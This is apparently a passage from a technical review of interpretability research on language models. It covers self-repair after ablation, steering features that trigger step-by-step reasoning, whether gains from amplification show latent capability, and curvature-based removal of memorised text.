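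In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They tested it on factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed more to the top answer. The late feed-forward blocks normally lowered the top answer's logit, but they lowered it less after the replacement. On average, the model made up for only part of the lost contribution.

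Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head. Part of it came from small sets of neurons that normally erase some of a head's output and erase less when that output is missing.

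Copy suppression is the form of resistance most directly tied to confidence. According to Ahmad and colleagues, McDougall and colleagues found an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logit of the token the model is currently predicting if that token has already appeared in the text. The head has more to suppress when the prediction is stronger.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a graded version of the effect in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed, one by one, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, copy suppression weakened until almost none was left. They then hid the retrieval heads' direct contribution from selected later heads only. Full removal had made the backup heads contribute more, but this narrower change did not, so the backup response depends on more than a direct link between the two groups.

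### Pushback in undamaged models

These findings might suggest that models detect damage and respond to it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the pushback is there all along. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations step by step from their natural values towards their values on the opposite statement, and measured how later components contributed to the verdict at each step:

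contribution = c + γλ

Here λ is 1 at the natural value, −1 at the opposite statement's value and 0 halfway between them. Each component has its own constants c and γ. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the verdict more as the signal behind it gets stronger.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion may not be typical, because the researchers had picked components that write words about truth or falsity. They fitted a line to each component at three values of λ, and the lines predicted the component's values at intermediate λ to within a median of 9% of its range. A component that switched on only after serious damage would not produce such a line. On this account, removing a signal weakens opposition that was already present.

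Ahmad and colleagues never raised λ above 1, but if the line continued past that point, amplification would strengthen the counterweights too. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to a logit difference and its counterweights subtract 2. Doubling the neuron then adds another 5 and subtracts another 2, for a gain of 3. The counterweights cancel 40% of the added effect whether or not the model starts out confident. Proportional counterweights can therefore explain why amplification is weak in general, but not why it would be weaker for confident answers. That would require the counterweights to grow more than proportionally as confidence rises. Copy suppression might behave this way, but the experiments above don't settle it.

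*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that points partly against the one the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means a right angle. When the researchers doubled a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion.

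The next layer cancelled an increase almost completely along some directions and enlarged it by about half along others. Two features of equal strength could therefore respond very differently to the same amplification, regardless of the model's confidence. The next layer also made corrections more often on numbers and punctuation than on common English words, so arithmetic prompts might resist amplification for reasons that have little to do with confidence.

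The correction began to weaken when the researchers more than doubled a layer's output. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this is why effective steering has sometimes required up to ten times a feature's highest natural value. They found no such correction in GPT-2, so it cannot explain Akhtar's results there.

If later components counteract the amplification, their contributions should become more negative as it increases, and holding those components at their original values should restore the gain. If layer-to-layer correction is the cause, a much stronger amplification should also overcome the resistance, whereas normalisation makes the response flatter as amplification increases.

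### A switch that is already on

The fourth possibility is that the component has already had its full effect, and nothing is cancelling the amplification. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for features that make a model start reasoning in writing. They gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training questions under two prompts, one asking for a direct answer without explanation and the other for step-by-step reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder at one layer to measure the strength of each feature at the first generated token. They shortlisted the features whose average strength differed most between the two prompts, steered each one separately on training questions, and kept those that helped.

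A single feature was enough to steer Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, while the Qwen models needed five and the Gemma models ten. He and colleagues steered by adding a multiple of the feature's typical size to its strength before the autoencoder's nonlinear function. Unlike scaling, this can activate a feature that is at zero. They then added only the resulting change to the residual stream, which kept the autoencoder's reconstruction error out of the model.

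They did this at the first generated token and left all later tokens alone. These are the results on GSM8K and on logic puzzles about three objects from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), as percentages of correct answers without and with steering:

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, step by step | BBH, direct | BBH, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 → 73.3 | 79.3 → 84.1 | 50.8 → 61.6 | 77.2 → 78.4 |
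| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 → 88.8 | 96.1 → 96.5 | 94.0 → 93.6 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 → 60.6 | 59.7 → 59.6 | 39.6 → 66.4 | 82.8 → 78.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 → 60.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 83.2 → 88.4 | 98.8 → 97.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 82.8 | 59.6 → 65.6 | 50.0 → 80.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 → 70.9 | 92.7 → 92.8 | 86.4 → 95.6 | 95.2 → 96.8 |

On GSM8K, steering greatly improved every model's accuracy under the direct prompt, but improved it little or not at all under the step-by-step prompt. A ceiling on accuracy does not fully explain this difference, because the difference remains when accuracy is measured in log-odds. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.14 under the direct prompt and 0.32 under the step-by-step prompt, and the 70B model gained 2.20 and 0.11.

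The steered models wrote out steps even though the prompt told them not to. Llama-3.1-8B's average response grew from 17 tokens to 83, still far below the 234 under the step-by-step prompt. In one example, the model's most likely first tokens were normally a dollar sign or a number, but with steering the most likely was "Let", which often begins an explanation. Steering the same single feature a few tokens later had almost no effect, presumably because the model had already begun to state an answer. Steering randomly chosen features gave an average accuracy of 26.1%, barely above the 24.5% without steering.

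He et al. conclude that the feature triggers a reasoning mode and adds little once the model is in that mode. On 200 GSM8K questions, the feature was more strongly active under the step-by-step prompt, but it did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones under either prompt. The feature therefore seems more like a switch for reasoning than a measure of its quality.

The evidence that this particular feature was already active is weaker. Its peak strength averaged 0.10 under the step-by-step prompt and 0.01 under the direct one, and its correlation with prompt type was only 0.14. The spread under the step-by-step prompt was four times the average, so the feature probably stayed at or near zero in many responses that contained written reasoning. The prompt may often start the reasoning without activating this feature. Steering would then add little because the model would already be writing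 out its reasoning.

Gemma-3-4B is the clear exception. On the logic puzzles, asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy from 59.6% to 50.0%, and steering then raised it to 80.8%. This gain was five times as large as under the direct prompt, the reverse of the usual pattern. Perhaps the prompt made the model write out steps without properly activating the features that trigger step-by-step reasoning. Measuring the features' strength on these puzzles would test this, but He and colleagues report such measurements only for GSM8K. Either way, the wording of a prompt does not reliably show whether amplification will help.

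If the component acts as a switch, the results should differ from those of the other three causes. Holding the normalisation or the later components fixed should not restore the gain, because nothing is cancelling it. The response should depend on whether the component's effect is already present, and turning the component off should have a much larger effect than turning it up.

### Suppression can hurt where amplification does nothing

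In Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues also subtracted the contributions of the 25 features most closely linked to reasoning, both while the model read the step-by-step prompt and while it wrote its answer. This suppression cut accuracy from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on the logic puzzles. Steering had raised the GSM8K score only from 61.1% to 62.5%. In log-odds, suppression lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2.43, while steering raised it by 0.06.

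A component can therefore be necessary even if amplifying it brings no gain. A researcher who amplified these features under the step-by-step prompt and saw no gain might wrongly conclude that they play no part in the answer. Testing whether a model depends on a component requires suppressing that component.

The two results are hard to compare because suppression covered 25 features at every step, while steering covered five at a single token. He and colleagues also report no control that suppressed 25 other features. The suppressed model scored below the 34.5% on GSM8K and 83.2% on the puzzles that the model normally reaches when asked for a direct answer, even though it still wrote at length, averaging 479 tokens on GSM8K. Suppression thus did more than switch off the reasoning mode, and some of the loss may reflect general damage to the computation.

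Asymmetry alone is also weak evidence for a switch, because the scale of measurement can produce it. Suppose an answer has log-odds of 5 and one component contributes 4 of them. Removing the component and doubling it both change the log-odds by 4, but removing it lowers the answer's probability from 0.993 to 0.731, while doubling it raises the probability only to 0.9999.

Any bounded scale can make a confident output seem to resist amplification. When Cheng and colleagues steered three models along a confidence direction, they lowered confidence ratings by 3.3 to 5.2 points on a scale from 0 to 9 but raised them by only 0.9 to 1.2. Yet in DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B, where this imbalance was greatest, the same kind of steering changed the probability of backtracking by similar amounts in both directions (−0.34 and +0.40). Since steering towards confidence did affect backtracking, the ratings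 probably rose so little because they were already near the top of the scale.

None of the four causes depends on whether the model recalled an answer or worked it out. Normalisation works the same way in both cases, copy suppression acts on whatever token the model is predicting, and a switch could equally trigger recall of a familiar solution. So although some memorised answers respond to amplification, resistance is not evidence of genuine ability, even when researchers have measured it in log-odds and ruled out a poor choice of components.

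### Why the lack of a gain on GPQA is different

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, steering had little effect even under the direct prompt. Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.7% without steering and 28.2% with it, while the 70B model went from 41.9% to 44.9%. The smaller model's answers averaged two tokens, so the direct prompt had not started any reasoning. This is therefore not another case in which steering adds little because reasoning was already active.

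On GPQA, the features seem to trigger step-by-step reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't help. Asking for it lowered the accuracy of all six models. Amplifying features that He and colleagues found by comparing the two prompts on GPQA raised accuracy on GSM8K and the logic puzzles, but not on GPQA itself. Suppression cut Qwen3-4B's GSM8K score by 49 points, but its GPQA score under the step-by-step prompt went from 18.8% to 21.7%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the features were necessary and already active, suppressing them should lower accuracy even though amplifying them does nothing, but on GPQA neither intervention made much difference.

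Truncated answers may be part of the reason. Qwen3-4B's step-by-step responses on GPQA averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that a limit of about 512 tokens cut most of them off before the model could state an answer. That would also explain why several models scored below chance. In a further test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, the steered responses averaged 3,742 tokens. Steering raised its accuracy under the direct prompt from 34.3% to 41.4%, close to the 42.9% it reached when asked to reason. The limit can't explain everything, because Llama-3.1-8B's steered answers averaged only 43 tokens and were no more accurate. That model may have lacked the knowledge that the questions require, which starting to reason would not supply.

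## What a gain from amplification shows

Steering Llama-3.1-8B to write out its steps tripled its accuracy on GSM8K under a direct prompt but did not improve its accuracy on GPQA. The model may already have been able to solve the GSM8K problems without doing so. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest, based on their own experiments, that some reasoning errors occur because a model has not sufficiently activated abilities it has acquired.

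The argument behind such conclusions has four steps:

1. Amplification strengthens something the model already computes, so it adds no information about the task.
2. The amplified model answers more questions correctly.
3. Whatever produced the extra right answers was therefore already in the weights.
4. Therefore the model had a latent capability for the task.

The claim that amplification adds no information is safest when a researcher multiplies a neuron's activation by the same number on every question. A fixed steering vector can't contain the answers to questions the researcher has never seen, but it can add anything that helps with all of them, such as a habit of explaining before answering. If the researcher chooses the steering direction for each kind of question, that choice also adds information about the questions. Training vectors or weights on examples of the task can teach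 the model a new skill.

Even if amplification only strengthens what was already in the weights, that may be much less than the ability being tested. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the right answer to 70 of them is "yes". A model that always answers "no" scores 30. Adding a vector that makes it always answer "yes" raises its score to 70, although the model can't work out any of the answers.

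### When one word is enough

Some gains come from a change in how the answer begins. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes steering vectors trained to improve a model's reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one vector in the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and a fully trained one, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first token of the answer. A similar vector in a Llama model mostly promoted "Step" and closed a smaller part of the gap. When the models always chose their most likely next token, supplying such an opening by hand worked better than last-layer steering.

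Here the gain shows that the base model could solve more problems than its usual score suggests, but a user could have found that out by adding a word to the prompt. Whether the ability counts as latent depends on how we define ordinary use. If ordinary use includes asking the model to show its working, the ability was never hidden. A researcher who wants to claim more has to compare the steered model with the unsteered model under a good prompt.

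### The direction between reasoning and recall

Hong and colleagues derived their reasoning direction by contrasting reasoning questions with recall questions. They had GPT-4o rate each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad test with ten options per question, from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (multi-step reasoning), and counted those above 0.5 as reasoning. They also put GSM8K and its multilingual version in the reasoning group, and a set of factual questions and the humanities part of a Chinese exam in the recall group.

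The position of a question's activation along the direction closely followed GPT-4o's rating, with a rank correlation of 0.840 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.752 in Mistral-7B. The researchers then added the direction on reasoning questions and subtracted it on recall questions, at a strength they had tuned on separate validation questions. These are some of the results for four base models, as percentages of correct answers:

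| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall (subtracted) | MMLU-Pro, reasoning (added) | GSM8K (added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

The labels classify questions, though, and a model may answer a "reasoning" question from memory. They also depend heavily on whether a question contains numbers. GPT-4o's instructions were to add 0.5 if a question contains numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step, so a question with a number and one calculation scores 0.8. In an example from the same instructions, a legal question scores only 0.35, although it is described as requiring multi-step reasoning. The direction may therefore represent the need for a calculation more closely than reasoning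 in general.

Hong and colleagues argue that the direction reflects more than surface patterns because it separates reasoning questions from recall questions across subjects, question formats and languages. A direction for calculation would also separate them, because the paper's non-English reasoning questions are all maths problems and its non-English recall questions all come from the humanities. Testing the direction on reasoning questions without numbers, such as syllogisms, and recall questions with numbers, such as dates, would show whether it tracks reasoning or calculation.

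A second difficulty is that Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o's label for each question to choose whether to add or subtract the direction, so the gains on both kinds of question partly depend on those labels. This is less serious than in Akhtar's film-review experiment, where the label was the answer itself. Here the label has only two values, which is far too little information to pick the right answer from ten options. Still, the choice of which ability to use came from outside the model. Hong and colleagues also report no test with random directions, which would show how much of the gain comes from trying several strengths and keeping the best.

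The researchers also examined MMLU-Pro questions where the label and the model's activation disagreed, for example where GPT-4o's rating indicated recall but the activation lay on the reasoning side. LLaMA3-8B had answered 184 of these wrongly. Pushing the activation to the side that matched the label raised accuracy on those 184 from 0 to 0.21, or about 39 correct answers. For example, the model had answered that a sound wave with four times the frequency travels at a quarter of the speed. After being pushed towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't change.

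Accuracy on questions the model got wrong can only go up. If the push had made the model choose at random among the nine other options, the model would have got about 20 right. The actual result is better than that, but a model's second choice is usually better than a random guess, so many kinds of disturbance might produce as large a gain. Hong and colleagues don't report how many right answers the same push would have turned wrong on comparable questions. The labels also fit the process only loosely. In the sound-wave example, a student could get the answer either by remembering the rule or by thinking about what determines the speed of sound.

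The results of subtracting the direction on maths problems are more relevant to the difference between ability and surface pattern. Accuracy fell further on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself. Slight suppression improved GSM8K scores a little. Hong and colleagues infer that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly answering from memory, which would need less of whatever the direction supports.

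That is a sensible way to combine an intervention with a perturbation test, and it gives better evidence than the gains do. But GSM-Symbolic also has larger numbers on average, which make the calculations harder, and a direction that supports calculation should matter more for harder calculations. If the gap persisted between each of the 100 original problems and variants with numbers of the same size, contamination would be the better explanation.

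### Steering towards correct answers

Two studies from October 2026 steer models towards correctness instead of reasoning, and reach opposite results. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) asked three models for short answers without explanation and sorted the questions by whether the answer was right. For every attention head, they computed the difference in mean activation between the two groups at the last token of the prompt.

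They then had to choose which heads to steer. They recorded how often each token t came first in right answers and in wrong ones, and gave each head the score

score = Σₜ (share of right answers starting with t − share of wrong answers starting with t) × (change in t's logit from steering the head)

A head scores well if steering it makes the model begin its answer the way its correct answers usually begin. The eight highest-scoring heads within a few late layers were steered. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from the steered models with the percentages from the same models under a direct prompt and a step-by-step prompt. MATH-500 and HARP contain harder, competition-style problems, and GSM-Plus contains altered GSM8K problems.

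| Model and test | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 89.8 | 92.3 |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4 | 88.0 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus | 65.6 | 80.4 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARP | 21.5 | 22.7 | 27.1 |

The controls are much stronger than Hong and colleagues', and they show that both the direction and the choice of heads matter. On MATH-500, steering eight random heads from the same layers left Llama's accuracy roughly unchanged, and steering the chosen heads in a random direction lowered it slightly. On GSM8K, where the model started at 65.0%, reversing the direction cut accuracy to 46.8%, and steering just one head still gave 75.1%.

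Right answers mostly began with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign. Presumably the models sometimes didn't follow the instruction and worked through the problem instead, and were right more often when they did. The "correctness" direction would then largely be a direction for showing working. When asked how much milk Mary gets if half of her 30 sheep give 1 kg each and the other half 2 kg, Llama normally answered 15 kg. Under steering it began with "To find", calculated the two halves separately and got the correct answer, 45 kg.

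The location of the heads supports this reading. When the researchers compared layers, steering only the last of Llama's 32 layers worked best. Steering there can change the next token, but no later attention block can use the altered state in a further step of reasoning. The chosen strength was also nearly 16 standard deviations of a head's normal variation along the direction, so the intervention is hardly restoring a component to its usual level.

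Steering also helped least where writing out steps helps least. For Llama on MATH-500 and HARP, the step-by-step prompt improved on the direct one by only about 5 points, and steering gained less than 3. Dutta and colleagues describe the effect in similar terms, as making the model start to derive an answer instead of stating one. Their steered models wrote less than models with a step-by-step prompt, which may be useful in practice. But the gain from steering adds little evidence about the models' abilities beyond what the step-by-step results already showed.

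The transfer to GSM-Plus and HARP is good evidence that the vectors don't store solutions to particular problems, since the researchers kept the heads, directions and strengths they had fitted on other tests. But a habit of showing one's working would transfer just as well. The transfer was also incomplete for Llama, whose accuracy rose by 0.94 in log-odds on GSM8K but by only 0.48 on GSM-Plus, from 60.4% to 71.1%.

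Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a network with only 3 million parameters from scratch on ChainSearch, a puzzle in which the player combines some of six numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, a player might try 6 × 75 = 450, abandon that attempt, and then find 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. The network writes down every operation, and it writes a special word when it abandons an attempt and goes back. It solved 71% of new puzzles.

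Probes could predict from the model's activations whether it would solve a puzzle, with an AUC of about 0.94 by the end of the solution. The researchers then steered the model with three kinds of vector: the probes' own directions, differences in means, and vectors trained directly to make a correct final answer more likely. They chose the settings on validation puzzles, then counted how many wrong answers each intervention fixed and how many right answers it spoiled on 256 test puzzles. The best results for attention heads were 5 fixed and 4 spoiled with a difference in means, and 5 fixed and 3 spoiled with a trained vector. Steering all 22 heads along the probes' directions fixed 3 and spoiled 7. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

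With so few changes, a single comparison can't exclude an improvement of two or three percentage points, but it can exclude one as large as those on GSM8K. The smallest of those was 13.6 points, which here would have meant solving a net 35 more puzzles out of 256. The vectors changed how long the solutions were and how often the network backtracked, but they didn't make it better at the puzzle.

The two results fit together if most of the COMPASS gain comes from getting a model to show its working. The ChainSearch network always shows its working, so an intervention can't switch that on. The reasoning feature from He and colleagues fits the same explanation, because it improved most models' GSM8K scores little or not at all once the prompt asked for steps. Differences in method could matter too. A tiny network trained on a single task may have no unused ability to reveal, and Nwadike and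 colleagues did not choose heads by their effect on the first token. Applying COMPASS under a step-by-step prompt would directly test whether the gain comes from showing the working, because a direction that makes the reasoning itself more accurate should still help there.

### When amplification includes training

A researcher can also use amplification to find useful components and then train them. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) do this in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, and they tested the method on GSM-Symbolic. They start from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, both written by the model. At least one solution in each pair comes from random sampling, so the model must be able to reach the right answer some of the time.

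To find where the wrong solution goes wrong, the researchers next feed the model longer and longer beginnings of the sampled solution and let it finish each one with its most likely tokens. The pivotal token is the one that, when added, changes the final answer from right to wrong (or from wrong to right, if the sampled solution is the correct one). In a problem about absent pupils, Gemma-2-9B had correctly worked out that there were 29 boys and had written that 6 girls were absent, followed by the word "but". Continuing with "the" led to the right answer, while continuing with "no" led to a wrong one.

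To find components that favour the right continuation, they give every neuron and every part of an attention head a mask value m between 0 and 1 and change its output h to

h → (1 + m)h

so that m = 1 doubles it. They then adjust the mask to minimise

loss = −(logit of the right token − logit of the wrong token) + λ × (sum of all mask values)

The last term keeps the selection small. Finally, the researchers remove the doubling and train only the weights of the selected components for up to 50 steps to widen the same logit difference. The gains below are in percentage points on 2,000 test questions. LoRA is a standard method that trains small additional matrices throughout the model.

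| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Components selected | Gain, selected only | Gain, all components | Gain, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Prakash and colleagues conclude that a small part of the model is mainly responsible for correct reasoning on these problems and that strengthening it improves the model. But training all components gained about as much as training only the selected ones, which weakens this conclusion. If the selected components were the circuit for reasoning, training only those should have had a clear advantage. Finding the right token mattered more. In Gemma-2-9B, a simpler method that just took the first difference between the two solutions gained only 4.1 points.

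The test also can't distinguish a strengthened ability from newly learned patterns. Training and test questions came from the same 100 templates. The researchers trained each model only on templates where its accuracy was below 80%, which left 26 for Gemma-2-9B. Its 512 training pairs gave it about 20 per template, perhaps enough to learn that "the" should follow "but" in the problem about absent pupils. Its accuracy rose by 7.4 points, or 148 questions. The 26 templates account for 520 of the test questions, so the whole gain could have come from them.

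Researchers normally use GSM-Symbolic to expose reliance on surface patterns, but it can't do that for a model trained on its templates. Scores on the science and maths subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, changed by no more than 0.8 points in any of the four models with selected components. Prakash and colleagues take this as a sign that the training did no damage. The scores also show no sign of a general improvement in mathematical reasoning, although including subjects such as anatomy makes them an insensitive measure of it. Training on some templates and testing on the others would be much more informative.

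Some evidence supports the latent-capability reading. The models had already produced a correct solution to every problem in the training pairs, and the researchers found that most errors were in the logic, not the arithmetic. But a model that samples many solutions will sometimes reach a correct answer by luck, so the argument needs a measure of how much the training added.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes one, in bits. Before each training example, one records how surprising the right answer y is to the model at that point, which is −log₂ p(y), and adds up these costs. One then subtracts what the same answers cost the fully trained model:

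excess = Σ cost before training on each example − Σ cost under the final model

Suppose four examples take 6, 1, 1 and 1 bits to encode as training proceeds, and the final model needs 1 bit for each. The excess is 9 − 4 = 5 bits, and the model learned nearly everything it needed from the first example, as we would expect if that example merely brought out an ability the model already had. If the examples took 6, 5, 5 and 4 bits instead, the excess would be 16 bits, and the model would still have been learning at the end. Counting bits is more informative than counting the components that changed, because a tiny component can absorb a lot of information over many examples.

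A gain from steering doesn't settle whether the intervention taught the model a capability or brought out one it already had. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), researchers froze an image-generating model and used reinforcement learning to train only steering vectors. The vectors improved the model more than reinforcement learning on its own weights had. A trained vector can evidently do what retraining does, whichever of the two that is.

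### What base models already know

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could recreate by steering the base model it came from. They first used a sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token.

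The base model then writes the solution while the reasoning model reads along. Where the two would choose different tokens, the reasoning model's activation determines the category, and the researchers add that category's vector to the base model. They measured success as

share recovered = (steered base − base) / (reasoning model − base)

These are the results for three reasoning models built on the base model Qwen2.5-32B, on 500 competition-style maths problems. The models differ in whether their developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful solutions, or distillation, which trains it to imitate another model's solutions.

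| Reasoning model | Training | Base (%) | Steered base (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three maths tests, the share averaged about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for five trained wholly or partly on other models' solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while distillation teaches it new steps. They acknowledge that the low figure might instead mean their method failed to find suitable vectors. In general, failing to raise accuracy is weak evidence that an ability is absent, because a better intervention might have succeeded.

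They tested which parts of the procedure were necessary in two of the models trained by reinforcement learning. The full procedure recovered about 77% of the gap. Random vectors of the same length made both models worse than the unsteered base model. Steering with the learned vectors but a randomly chosen category still recovered 20% to 28%. Some of the gain may therefore come from a general effect, such as more complete solutions, but most of it depends on choosing the right kind of step.

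The reasoning model makes that choice, and this passes information to the base model. The researchers argue that steering only 5% to 12% of tokens can't convey enough to produce correct answers, but it can convey more than those percentages suggest. In a 300-token solution, steering 15 tokens with one of 15 categories each could convey up to 59 bits, and a whole number below 1,000 takes only about 10. It would be odd for the vectors to encode numbers, but a push towards going back when the base model has made a mistake does signal that something is wrong.

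The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. These base models can carry out individual reasoning steps that they often fail to use, and this can reasonably be called a latent capability. This doesn't show that they could have solved the problems unaided, because knowing when to check a result is part of being able to solve them.

### Controls that would support the inference

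Before treating a gain as good evidence of latent capability, researchers would need to give the unsteered model its best ordinary prompt and let it write as much as the steered model does. Any gain that disappears under this comparison came from the format. They should also fix the direction, sign, strength and timing of the intervention before seeing the test questions, or derive them from the model's own activations. As a control, they should tune a random direction in the same way, because choosing the best of several strengths can produce a small gain by itself. The test should include kinds of problems that weren't used to fit the intervention and, as in any perturbation test, some questions altered so that the right answer changes.

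Answers that an intervention corrects should be counted separately from those it spoils. A net gain of 10 questions could mean that it corrected 10 answers and spoiled none, or that it corrected 60 and spoiled 50, but only the first result looks like the intervention amplified a real ability. If the intervention simply favours one kind of answer, it should spoil answers to questions where that kind is wrong.

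Another control would help with methods that involve training. Researchers could apply the same procedure to a task that the model cannot know, such as an invented operation a ◇ b whose rule, say 3a + 2b − 7, appears nowhere in the questions. Multiplying existing activations by a constant should not improve performance on this task. If a training procedure produces a sizeable gain on it from as few examples as it used on the real task, then the procedure can give the model a new ability, and its gain on the real task is weak evidence that the model already had that ability.

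None of the five main studies above ran all of these controls, and even a gain that passed them would only be evidence of what a model can do, not of how it normally answers. GPT-2 might have a latent ability to draw inferences but still complete the Socrates prompt by copying. A researcher has to remove part of the model's computation to find out what an unamplified answer depended on.

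## Removing memorised material to see what survives

It is hard to know which part of a model to remove to erase memorised text, because the text seems to be stored across much of the network. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) deleted the parts of a model's weights that matter least on average. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) took a model that seems to have seen its test questions and undid its latest training in a few layers.

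Both studies treat what survives removal as closer to real ability. That inference can be wrong. Removal can break a real ability because few inputs use it, and a memorised answer can survive because the model stores it in several places.

### Why memorised text has low curvature on average

Loss curvature measures how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move in some direction. Near a low point of the loss, moving the weights a small distance ε raises the loss by about

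½κε²

where κ is the curvature in that direction. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, used a related curvature, measured around each training image, to tell how far a network had memorised that image. If a network has memorised one example exactly, a small disturbance is enough to spoil the match, so the loss on that example is sharply curved.

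Merullo and colleagues average curvature over many examples, so a direction that is sharp on one memorised passage can have a lower average than a direction the model uses on every passage. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 passages. One direction in its weights serves only to recite passage 17, with a curvature of 500 on that passage and 0 on the others. Another direction supports grammar and has a curvature of 2 on every passage. The reciting direction is 250 times as sharp on passage 17, but its average over all the passages is 0.5, a quarter of the grammar direction's. Deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove recitation first.

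### The edit step by step

A large model has far too many weights for anyone to compute every curvature, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC on one weight matrix W at a time. For each token, let a be the vector that enters W, and let g be the gradient of the loss at W's output, which records how strongly the loss responds to each number there. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of training text and computed

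A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

The eigenvectors vⱼ of A are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue μⱼ is the average squared size of the input along vⱼ. The eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of G describe the gradients in the same way. The researchers then rewrote the matrix as a sum of components, each of which reads one input direction and writes to one output direction:

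W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

A small change in Cᵢⱼ changes the loss on one token in proportion to (uᵢ·g)(vⱼ·a), and the component's curvature is roughly the average square of that product. K-FAC treats the two factors as independent and so estimates the curvature as λᵢμⱼ. K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers, as *AI Engram* (2026) points out.

Finally, the researchers ranked the components by λᵢμⱼ, kept the largest until their products made up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. If the λs are 3 and 1 and the μs are 4 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Keeping 60% of the total leaves only the first component.

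In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with published training data, the researchers kept 60% in layers 23 to 25. They edited only the neurons' reading vectors (each neuron in OLMo-2 has two). The curvature statistics don't require a list of memorised passages, but the researchers used known memorised passages to choose the layers and the percentage to keep.

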